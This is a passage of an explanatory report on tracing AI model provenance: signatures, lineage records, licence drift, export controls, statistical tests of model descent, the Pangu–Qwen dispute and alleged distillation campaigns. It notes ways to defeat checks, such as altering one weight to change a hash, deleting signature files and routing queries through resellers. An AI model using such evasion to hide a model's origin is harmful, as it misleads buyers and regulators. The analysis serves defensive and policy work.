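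The check doesn't show how the developer trained the model, what data went into it or which earlier model it came from. It also doesn't show that the publisher had any right to the weights, so a thief could sign a stolen model under their own name and pass the check. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add details such as training data sources and the hardware used, but unless someone else verified them, those details would only be the publisher's signed claims.

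### Recording where a model came from

The simplest lineage record is a field on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. An uploader can name the "base model" that a new model derives from and say how the new model was made. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these fields to draw family trees. One tree starts with an IBM model and contains 147 models across five generations.

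A bill of materials is a more detailed record, which software companies use to list every component in a product with its origin and licence. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have AI extensions that can list models and datasets. These extensions standardise how developers record a model's ancestry, but someone still has to supply the information.

A signed log of training steps goes further by recording each step as it happens. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype built at Intel that runs each step in a protected part of the processor, hashes its inputs and outputs, and signs the record with a key from that hardware. Each record also contains the hash of the previous step's record, so a checker can follow the chain backwards and notice if a step is missing.

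The prototype slowed training by less than 8%, but Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning two fairly small models, and they acknowledge that extending these hardware proofs to AI processors is still difficult. A developer who wanted to hide a model's ancestry could also do some of the training elsewhere and start the log afterwards.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes mathematical proofs that training followed stated rules, but calls verification "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

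### Where the record breaks

Most models on Hugging Face have no such log, so users rely on what uploaders choose to write. In this invented example, a clinic wants to use a medical model that fits on a laptop:

| Model | How somebody made it | What its record shows | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A laboratory trained it from scratch | The laboratory's signature | Proof of what data the laboratory used |
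| Fine-tune | A software firm trained the base model further on medical questions | The firm's signature and the base model's name | Proof that it came from that base model, and from which version |
| Merge | A hobbyist averaged the fine-tune's weights with those of a legal-advice model | The fine-tune's name and a permissive licence | The legal-advice model, whose licence bans commercial use |
| Compressed copy | Another user rounded the merged weights to save space | That user's signature and the merged model's name | Proof that the user rounded the weights honestly |

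The laboratory's signature doesn't cover the fine-tuned model, because further training changes the weights and therefore the hash. The firm has to sign its own version. It lists the laboratory's model in the base-model field, but that field contains a name rather than a hash, so it doesn't identify the exact file.

The merge obscures the model's ancestry more. If a weight is 0.2 in the medical model and 0.6 in the legal one, it becomes 0.4 in the merged model. Many other pairs of numbers also average 0.4, so nobody can recover both parents from the merged file alone, and the hobbyist named only one of them.

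The last step is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 would shrink a model with 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes to about 4. The clinic checks the signature on the compressed copy and finds it valid. By following the names back, the clinic can find the merged model, the fine-tune and the base model, but not the legal-advice model or its ban on commercial use.

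If each record contained its parents' hashes, the clinic could confirm which files the uploaders meant, but the hobbyist could still leave a parent out.

### Repeating the compression

A user can check some steps by repeating the work and comparing hashes, rather than trusting the record. Software projects already do this. In continuous tests, more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when rebuilt from the source code.

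Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether users could do the same with compressed models. They checked the 200 most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, excluding two without GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded the compiler settings and type of processor that the uploader used to compress the model.

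Those details matter because computers don't all round numbers in the same way. Some combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation and round once, while others round after each. The difference is tiny, but it can change the stored weights, and then the hashes won't match even if everyone was honest.

The result of 0 out of 198 is a harsh measure, because GGUF has no field for this information, and at least three of the files could be reproduced by guessing the settings. Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories, but the uploader's description was enough for only one. Once they added the compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they could reproduce seven of the eight exactly on ordinary PC processors.

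This result is encouraging, though all four repositories came from one unusually open uploader. The compiler setting that made different machines produce matching results had no measurable effect on the quality of the one model tested. Uploaders could therefore make many compressed models checkable by publishing a few more details.

Even an exact match would show only that the compression was done as claimed. If somebody had hidden a harmful behaviour in the original weights, the compressed copy could contain it too. Fine-tuning is also much harder to repeat than compression, because it takes more computing power and the training data may be private.

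### How much ancestry is missing

Many uploaders leave the fields for licence and method of derivation blank. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that more than half of these entries were empty. They trained software to fill the gaps from each model's configuration file and tags, which raised the number of family chains with a method listed at each step from 31,795 to 131,788. The extra chains rely on informed guesses, which may help an investigator but shouldn't go into a certificate as facts.

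*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face name any training data.

Documentation also gets shorter with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the page that describes a model, was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models had cards labeled as automatically generated.

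In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), only 27.9% of those who publish models and 31.4% of those who build on them had traced a model beyond its immediate parent. The most common obstacles were undocumented base models and information scattered across several websites. Only 50 of the 697 publishers and 95 of the 1,838 users invited replied. People who care about documentation were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower.

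Only about 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models that are at least two derivations away from the original, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Most users therefore have only one or two steps to check, if the uploader has named the parent model.

### What happens to licence terms

Licences are a useful test of these records because many require later users to pass on the terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who distributes a derived model to include a copy of the licence. Laufer and colleagues looked at 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence changed in 15% of them. Most of the changes were from restrictive to permissive licences, and Gemma's licence was most often replaced by Apache-2.0 and MIT, which contain no such restrictions.

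Jewitt and colleagues followed licences further, from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application using that model. Of 232,270 such chains, 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. Where all three items had a declared licence, permissive licences remained through to the application 95.1% of the time. Each type of licence with stricter conditions did so less than 7% of the time.

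One example is StarCoder, a code-writing model whose licence prohibits certain uses. Jewitt and colleagues found 321 applications that used it and declared a licence, and 314 of those did not keep StarCoder's type of licence.

Some of these changes may be lawful. Developers often argue that training on a dataset is fair use, in which case the dataset's licence may not bind the model. Courts decide fair use case by case (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*). The study also compared licence labels rather than the full legal terms. But a user who sees only the last label can't tell whether a change was lawful or careless.

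Even permissive licences usually require a copy of the licence text, and the same audit found that 95.8% of the permissively labelled models it checked didn't include one. This suggests carelessness more than fraud, since uploaders had little to gain by leaving out the text. In the survey, publishers most often blamed incomplete documentation on lack of time. Training software could fill in the parent's name, hash and licence automatically, and Hugging Face could refuse uploads that left them blank.

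### Why a certificate won't stop a thief

Signatures and ancestry records would not help much against somebody who wants to hide where a model came from. Weights are easy to copy, and an unsigned copy works as well as a signed one. The OpenSSF signature is stored in a separate file, so a thief can delete it.

Keeping a list of stolen models' hashes would not help much either. A thief could change one weight out of 8 billion by the smallest possible amount. Nobody would notice a difference in the model's answers, but its hash would no longer match the one on the list. Ordinary fine-tuning or compression would also change the hash, even when nobody is trying to evade detection.

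Signing could help a little after a theft. A developer could put the hash of its weights in a public log while keeping the weights secret. If an identical file turned up elsewhere, the developer could use the log to show that it had the file first. An altered copy would have a different hash, so the developer would need statistical tests of whether it descends from the original.

These are strong objections to using certificates as a defence against theft, but signing is still useful. A hospital that wants an untampered model has good reason to check the signature, just as a pharmacist has reason to scan a pack of pills, and it would lose very little by refusing anything unsigned. A laboratory that knowingly uses stolen weights has no reason to check, so the developer has to rely on security measures to prevent the theft.

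### Weights as controlled goods

Governments have also tried to require permission to export model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rules discussed earlier for chips, added a US export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS feared that such models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or run mass surveillance. The law firm Steptoe says these would have been the first export controls on model weights.

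The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, roughly what 30,000 H100s could do in three months at 40% of their top speed. According to another law firm, Perkins Coie, BIS used the amount of computation as a proxy for a model's capability.

The rule had large exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explains that companies with headquarters in the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. The control also didn't apply to open-weight models. This exemption made sense for enforcement, since a licence can do little about a file that anyone may download, but it let companies avoid the control by publishing their weights.

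The control never took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the whole framework and told its officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the framework would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. None of those reasons was specific to weights. BIS formally withdrew the weights classification in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips.

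On 16 October 2026, China published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of the core technologies of large models trained on important sensitive state data (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any particular country (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026).

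The draft would also cover companies that deploy models overseas if the models contain restricted technology. It would not cover foreign customers who use a model through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore let a customer in Singapore send questions to a model in Shanghai, but might need permission to put the weights on a server in Singapore. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt. The list isn't final, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

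The American threshold depended on how much computation was used to train a model, and the proposed Chinese ban depends partly on what data was used. An official who had the weights could count them and check the signature, but couldn't determine the computation or the data from the file. Enforcement would rely on the developer's own training records, and a company that wanted to export a forbidden model would have good reason to falsify them.

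## Testing whether one model descends from another

Anyone with access to two models can compare them, even when the training record is missing or false. The clinic with the compressed medical model, for instance, could test it against the legal-advice model that the hobbyist left out. Such tests look for accidental features that a descendant inherits and an unrelated model would be very unlikely to share.

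How much a tester can do depends on access. With an open-weight model, the tester can compare its weights directly with those of the other model. If a company runs the model only on its own servers, the tester has to send it questions and study the replies. Some services also report the probability that the model gave each word, and *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats access to these probabilities as a middle case.

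### Comparing the weights

Developers normally start training from random weights, so two laboratories that train the same design on the same data will still start from different weights. Traces of these starting weights survive training, and a fine-tuned model keeps the traces from its parent.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use these traces in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to calculate a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least as closely as the two being tested. They compared all 210 pairs among 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 2. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs. One fine-tuned model had trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a third of the amount originally used to train Llama 2, and the test still linked it to its parent. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a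 leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) presents a method for comparing models of different sizes and designs, usually using only the table of weights that represents each token. The method classified every pair correctly on a public benchmark. In a harder trial, Zhang and Goldstein discarded this table from a small Qwen model, gave the model a different vocabulary and trained it further. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, the new table held too little information to show a link to the original model, but by 3.3 billion the link was unmistakable.

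A match in the weights shows that two models are related, but either could be the parent, or both could descend from a third. Zhang and Goldstein say their method can't yet work out family trees, so an investigator would also need release dates or training records.

### Using the order of the training data

Many companies never release their weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a suspect model using only its replies, provided that the original developer knows the order of its own model's training data. The method is named after palimpsests, parchments on which traces of older writing remain under the new.

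Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the order can help identify a particular training run. If one model descends from another, it should assign slightly higher probability to the texts the original model saw late in training than to those it saw early. An unrelated model should not show this pattern, even if it trained on the same texts, because it saw them in a different random order.

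The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. The developer takes n texts from its training data, ranks them by their position in training, and ranks them again by how likely the suspect model finds them. If d is the difference between a text's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

It equals 1 if the two rankings are identical and averages zero if they are unrelated.

Some texts are easier than others for any model, which adds a lot of noise. The developer can remove much of it by subtracting the score of a reference model known to be unrelated. In this invented example with five texts, the scores are logarithms of probabilities, so a score closer to zero means that the model finds the text more likely:

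| Position in training | Suspect's score | Reference model's score | Difference | Rank of difference | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −212 | −208 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −180 | −179 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −251 | −254 | +3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | −197 | −198 | +1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | −233 | −239 | +6 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Without the reference model, the suspect's raw scores would have given a correlation of −0.3 and hidden the pattern.

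The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation this high. Five texts can come in 120 orders, and the shuffle made each equally likely. Only five orders give a correlation of 0.9 or more: the perfect match and the four that swap two neighbouring texts. So the p-value is 5/120, or about 4%.

Real correlations are much weaker, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the developer needs many more texts. For large samples, Kuditipudi and colleagues convert the correlation to a p-value with a standard formula, t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)). A correlation of 0.01 is not statistically significant with 1,000 texts (p is about 0.38), but p falls to about 0.0008 with 100,000 texts and to around 10^-23 with a million.

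### How well the order test works

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers published their training data in order. The models had 1 billion to 12 billion weights. They used 100,000 tokens of training text for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. The test gave p-values of roughly 10^-8 or less for all but six of the models.

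At that threshold, the test would wrongly flag an unrelated model as a descendant about once in 100 million comparisons and miss about 15% of these known descendants. Three of the weakest results came from small Pythia models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text.

Further training weakens the signal, but a developer can partly make up for this by testing more text. After one OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, the researchers needed 64 million tokens of text to get a p-value below 10^-10. For a second model, which had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, they needed 256 million tokens of text to get below 10^-4.

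The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of a Pythia model that researchers often use. The documentation lists the training data as the version with duplicates removed, but the model's scores matched the order of the version that still had duplicates, with a p-value of 10^-60.

Testing is harder when a developer has only some text that it suspects came from a descendant of its model. One approach is to count phrases that the text shares with each batch of training data, but this takes several hundred thousand tokens, far more than a typical social-media account would provide. Another is to retrain the last part of the original model several times with the data in different orders and see which version assigns the text the highest probability. This worked with as few as 320 tokens on tiny models, but it lost power after fine-tuning on even 1% as much data as the original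 training used. Repeating this retraining would also be expensive for a large model.

Only someone with the training order can run these tests, and companies may not want to reveal their data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. But a judge would need to know that the order was genuine. A dishonest developer could query a rival's model first and then invent a training order that matched its scores. A developer could rule this out by putting a hash of the order in a public log before the rival's model came out.

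### Looking for shared mistakes

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) test whether one language model descends from another by looking for shared wrong answers, because good models will share right answers even if they are unrelated. They start with 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions and pick 40 that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model usually doesn't. They then put each question to the suspect model four times, with the options in different positions, and count how many of the 160 replies match the original's mistakes.

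In one example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions. A separately trained Qwen model matched the original on only 10, which is what guessing would produce with four options. On 40 random questions the gap was much narrower, at 32 matches against 21.

The tester needs the original model's probabilities to choose the questions, but only ordinary text replies from the suspect model. Choosing the questions took about four and a half minutes and checking a suspect took 38 seconds, so this test takes far less compute than one that uses millions of tokens.

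Zhang and colleagues tested 56 public models with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion weights, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions. Of the 770 pairs they compared, 98 were related. The method gave a related pair a higher score than an unrelated one 96.7% of the time. When they set the threshold to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, or about seven, the method detected 87.8% of the related pairs, or 86 of the 98. Changing the suspect model's instructions or settings did little to weaken detection, and the method detected 93.5% of related pairs in a separate trial of such changes.

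These figures may not hold for other models. Hu and colleagues reported high detection rates and almost no false positives for their method, LLMPrint, on 463 further-trained models and 230 compressed ones. On Stemma's benchmark, LLMPrint caught only 7.1% of related pairs at the same 1% threshold, partly because many of the original models received plain text while the suspect models received text in a chat format, which disrupted the older methods. When all the models received plain text, the best older method caught 81.6% of related pairs and Stemma caught 89.8%. An independent trial of Stemma on new models would therefore be more useful than a more precise result on the same benchmark.

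Heavy further training can also erase a model's resemblance to its parent. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares 165 models by how often each gives various one-token replies. One of them is a Nemotron model that Nvidia built from Llama 3.3, as it openly documented. The model's replies were closer to Qwen's than to those of any Llama model, so a tester relying on replies alone would have named the wrong parent.

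The same comparison raised questions about Palmyra X5, which the company Writer marketed as its own model. Its replies differed from those of an open-weight Qwen model by 0.141, about the same as the typical difference between two samples from one model (0.140). This is a good reason to ask Writer for its training records but a weak basis for a penalty, because the method wrongly matches 7.3% of different models at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

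All of these tests are less reliable against someone trying to hide a model's descent. Some can also support a false accusation. *SELF* (2025) reports that, under certain methods, carefully chosen inputs can make unrelated models look related, so the accuser shouldn't be the only one to choose the inputs.

### One suspect and thousands of candidates

An error rate of 1% sounds low, and it is tolerable when a developer suspects one particular rival. It causes trouble when an investigator has a model of unknown origin and compares it with every model that might be its parent. Assuming that the errors are independent, false matches grow like this:

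| Unrelated candidates | Expected false matches at a 1% error rate | Chance of at least one | Error rate needed to keep that chance near 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 100 | almost certain | 0.0001% |

Comparing a model with all 317,133 language models in the Hugging Face study described earlier would produce about 3,170 false matches. The true parent might match too, but the investigator couldn't tell it from the false matches on that basis alone.

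A stricter threshold helps only if somebody knows its true error rate. Stemma's benchmark has 672 unrelated pairs. Even if none had caused a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, which is far too high for a search through 10,000 candidates. Measuring an error rate of one in a million this way would take millions of unrelated pairs. The order test avoids this problem because its error rate follows from the random shuffle. At a threshold of 10^-8, comparing 10,000 unrelated candidates would give a 0.01% chance of any false match. But the investigator would need the training order of every candidate.

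In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test all the candidates together. Their method sends the same prompts to the suspect and every candidate, then measures how much each candidate's replies differ from the suspect's. If one candidate's replies are closer to the suspect's than chance would explain, the method moves that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

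The researchers tested the method on 455 models from Hugging Face with up to 3 billion weights. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, its list contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 names. The method needs only the models' replies, although the researchers normally used 100,000 prompts. Its definition of descent covers fine-tuning, compression and some design changes. The signal is weaker for a grandparent than for a parent.

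The "provable" guarantee is that, with enough prompts, the list will include every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. The list may also include models that aren't ancestors. Excluding them reliably would require every true ancestor to be clearly closer to the suspect than every unrelated model is, and Qiu and colleagues found that larger pools were more likely to contain an unrelated model that resembles the suspect, such as one from the same family. The list is therefore most useful for deciding whose weights or records to examine next.

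Pairwise tests did worse in the comparison when none of the candidates was the true parent. A single false match was enough to wrongly flag a model, and each extra candidate made a false match more likely.

### Did Huawei's Pangu come from Qwen?

Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025). The paper claims that Huawei built the model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, which means copying its weights into a larger design and continuing training.

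Each layer of a language model has four tables of weights that control which earlier words it attends to. Yoon and colleagues measured the spread (standard deviation) of the numbers in each table and plotted it from the first layer to the last. They then calculated how closely one model's curves followed another's.

Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed very similar when one model was known to descend from another, including a case in which Alibaba upcycled a smaller Qwen model in much the same way.

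The accusers had other evidence. Huawei's code still contained a 2024 copyright notice from the Qwen team, according to zhangxinyue (2025), a writer for the Chinese business site TMTPost. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, reported that a self-described former employee also claimed Pangu had reused parts of Qwen.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the relevant rules. HonestAGI's analysis was later deleted from GitHub, where it had been posted, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

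The copyright notice is weak evidence that Huawei's model descends from Qwen. It shows that Huawei used Qwen's code, which the company admits, but a developer can run borrowed code on weights it trained from scratch. The supposed former employee's claim would be stronger evidence if that person had produced training records.

The correlation of 0.927 is striking, but twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated models score that high, so it can't be converted into a p-value. Pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, and Yoon and colleagues attribute the range of scores in that family to ordinary variation among models that share training methods. If so, similar training methods alone can produce a score close to Pangu's. The test also reduces each table of millions of weights to a single number, which discards most of the evidence.

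On balance, the paper gives good grounds for suspicion, and Huawei's denial, which comes from an interested party, doesn't remove them. But there are better tests. Both models' weights are public, so anyone can compare them in much more detail. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu in their comparisons and described its origin as "unclear". Alibaba could run the order test, since it should know the order of Qwen's training data. Huawei could let an independent examiner see saved copies of Pangu from the first days of training, which would look very different if training had started from Qwen instead of random weights.

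### When a model learns from another's answers

A developer can benefit from someone else's model without copying its weights, by training a new model on its answers. This is called distillation, and it leaves no file to trace because the original weights never leave the company that holds them.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the US agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies allege, for example, that Moonshot used large amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They accept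 that distillation is a legitimate research technique but object to the scale, the evasion of regional blocks and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

The advisory names specific companies and models but includes little of the evidence behind its accusations. Some of the dates also look wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although neither came out until later in 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of its V3 model, in which case only the dates are wrong. But it can't have used them to train the original R1, which it released in January 2025.

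Tests of weights can't check these claims. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one learned entirely from the other's answers. An investigator has to rely on other evidence, and each kind leaves a gap:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The American company's usage logs | That certain accounts collected answers in bulk | Who was behind the accounts, and whether anyone trained a model on the answers |
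| Payment and network records | Which company controlled the accounts | What it did with the answers |
| Similar replies from the new model | That it may have learned from the older one | Whether both simply learned from similar data |
| The new model's training data or staff testimony | That the developer trained on the answers | Little, if the records are genuine |

The logs are the easiest place to start. The agencies advise American companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, subscriptions used far more than one person could manage, and traffic as heavy as a large business's. They also want companies to share what they find, because the distillers allegedly spread their requests over several providers. Many requests went through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide the customer, so a log might show only the reseller's name.

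Similar answers are weaker evidence of descent than they seem. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models of different origins often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two models trained separately on similar data could behave more alike than a model and its descendant. A new model may also resemble another because its training data included web pages where people had posted that model's answers. An American company could get stronger evidence by adding a rare, harmless quirk to the answers it gives suspicious accounts, then checking whether a rival's model shows the same quirk.

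### What "derived from" should mean

Researchers who test for descent define it differently. Zhu and colleagues would call a distilled model independent of its teacher, the model whose answers it was trained on. Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related if they began from the same random weights, even if nobody copied anything after training began. Stemma's benchmark treats a distilled model as a relative of the base model whose weights it uses, and doesn't test for a link to the teacher. These definitions are reasonable for experiments, but a court could reach opposite verdicts on the same model depending on which test it relied on.

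Suppose a licence forbids anyone to sell a model "derived from" Model A. A company takes Model B, trains it on 5 million answers from Model A and sells the result. If "derived" refers only to weights, the company has complied with A's licence, and only B's licence could restrict the sale. If "derived" also covers learning from answers, the company has broken A's licence, even though no test of weights would show that its model descends from Model A.

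A definition of descent that covered all learning from another model's answers would be too broad. So much text on the web now comes from chatbots that almost any new model has learned something from them, often without its developer's knowledge. A law or licence could instead cover any reuse of weights, which investigators can test for directly when they have both files. It could cover distillation only if the developer deliberately collected another model's answers for training, and only above a minimum amount, such as 100 million tokens. Investigators would then need the developer's data records to prove a breach, so the rule would also have to specify how long developers must keep them.

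## What can be asked of buyers who cannot trace every sale

A law can require developers to keep records of their own training. Deciding what to require of later buyers is harder, because they depend on records that others kept or lost. These buyers include the operator considering forty used servers and a hospital buying software that contains a third party's language model.

One view is that the law shouldn't impose a duty nobody can meet. In a June 2026 letter, French Hill and Bill Huizenga, leaders of the House Financial Services Committee, make this case against the US conflict-minerals rule, which requires companies to report whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products came from Congo or its neighbours. They call the rule "unworkable" and cite a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours trying to comply. They add that the Commerce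 Department itself could not determine whether the minerals smelters processed had financed armed groups.

People may also ignore such a duty. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, reports that some companies took a 2017 statement by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which runs the scheme, to mean that the SEC would not enforce penalties. Some may have stopped complying as a result.

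The opposing view is that excusing ignorance rewards people who don't ask. GAO heard of distributors that refused to answer their customers' surveys because they were not the manufacturers. Some smelters left audit programmes, arguing that the rule didn't apply to many of their customers.

Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, makes a similar complaint about chips. In fiscal 2025 Nvidia booked 18% of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore but sent less than 2% of its shipments there. Nvidia published both figures and explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices, which is normal practice. Still, a company that records sales on this scale by invoice address may not learn where its chips go unless someone requires it to ask.

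### How quickly a chain of records fails

Suppose five companies have sold the servers in turn, and each had a 95% chance of keeping a true record of its sale. If the failures are independent, the whole chain is intact with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%. The result depends heavily on how careful each seller is and how many there are:

| Chance that each seller keeps a true record | Two sellers | Five sellers | Ten sellers |
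|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |

The reseller may also have collected the forty servers from several data centres. With four separate chains of five sellers each, the chance that all the records survive would be only 36%. Failures will often cluster, because a smuggler may own several of the companies in a chain, or records in one country may be poor. Clustering leaves more chains fully intact, but each broken chain may be missing several records.

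A missing record is weak evidence of smuggling. In the earlier example, 50 of every 1,000 used chips on sale were illicit. Suppose all 50 have a gap in their records, as do 23% of the 950 lawful chips. Then about 270 chips have gaps, and 19% of those are illicit. A buyer who refused every chip with a gap would turn away more than four lawful chips for each illicit one, and a law that required this would seriously damage the second-hand market. If smugglers forged their records, gaps would be even less informative.

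### When tracing pays

A buyer who cares only about money will trace the servers if that costs less than the penalty it expects to avoid. The expected penalty is the chance that the servers are illicit, times the chance that the authorities find out, times the loss if they do.

Suppose the forty servers cost $8 million and have a 5% chance of being illicit. The authorities detect one illicit purchase in ten, and a buyer they catch loses the servers and pays a $4 million fine, losing $12 million in total. The buyer's expected loss is 0.05 × 0.10 × $12 million, or $60,000. If lawyers charge $100,000 to trace five sales, the buyer saves money by not tracing them. Tracing is worth even less if it would expose only half of illicit deals.

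To make tracing worthwhile at that price, the government would have to raise the total loss above $20 million or detect more than one illicit purchase in six. A loss that large could bankrupt a small operator, and BIS already struggles to complete its existing checks. Making the check cheaper looks more promising, since a $1,000 check would be worthwhile even if it caught only one illicit deal in fifty.

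If the reseller offers the servers for 10% below the market price, the buyer saves $800,000, more than 13 times the expected penalty. A buyer who suspects something is wrong may therefore have a strong financial reason to go ahead, so investigators should treat a large unexplained discount as a warning sign.

These figures assume that the buyer pays whenever the authorities find the servers. If the law punishes only buyers who knew, and prosecutors can prove knowledge in one case in five, the expected penalty falls to $12,000. Asking questions could then increase the buyer's risk of punishment, because prosecutors might use the emails as proof. Lawmakers can remove this incentive not to ask by treating buyers who skip a cheap, obvious check as if they had known what it would show.

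### Four laws and their results

Governments have written this kind of duty in at least four ways. They differ mainly in who bears the loss when nobody can trace a good:

| Law | What it requires | Who loses if tracing fails |
|---|---|---|
| US conflict-minerals rule | Companies investigate and publish what they find | Hardly anyone, since a company may report that it doesn't know |
| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | Importers overcome a presumption that certain Chinese goods involve forced labour | The importer, who can't bring in the goods |
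| Price cap on Russian oil | Shippers and insurers collect evidence of the price, often a signed declaration | The governments behind the cap, since the declaration protects the firm |
| EU deforestation law, as amended | The first company to sell a product in the EU traces it to a plot of land | That company; later buyers have much lighter duties |

**Disclosure** has produced many filings but few answers. Under the conflict-minerals rule, a company first makes a "reasonable" inquiry into the minerals' country of origin. If they may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, it must investigate their source and chain of custody (due diligence) and file a report. GAO examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings from 2023. It estimates that 62% of the companies that carried out due diligence could not determine where their minerals came from. Only 15% could say whether the minerals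 had financed armed groups, and all of these said they had not.

The share of companies unable to determine the source shows little sign of improvement. It was 67% for 2015 filings, according to GAO (2016), and 53% for 2022 filings, according to an earlier edition of GAO's *Conflict Minerals*. Both recent figures have margins of error of up to ten percentage points. Preliminary inquiries have improved more, with the share of companies reaching some conclusion at that stage rising from 30% in 2014 to 63% in 2023.

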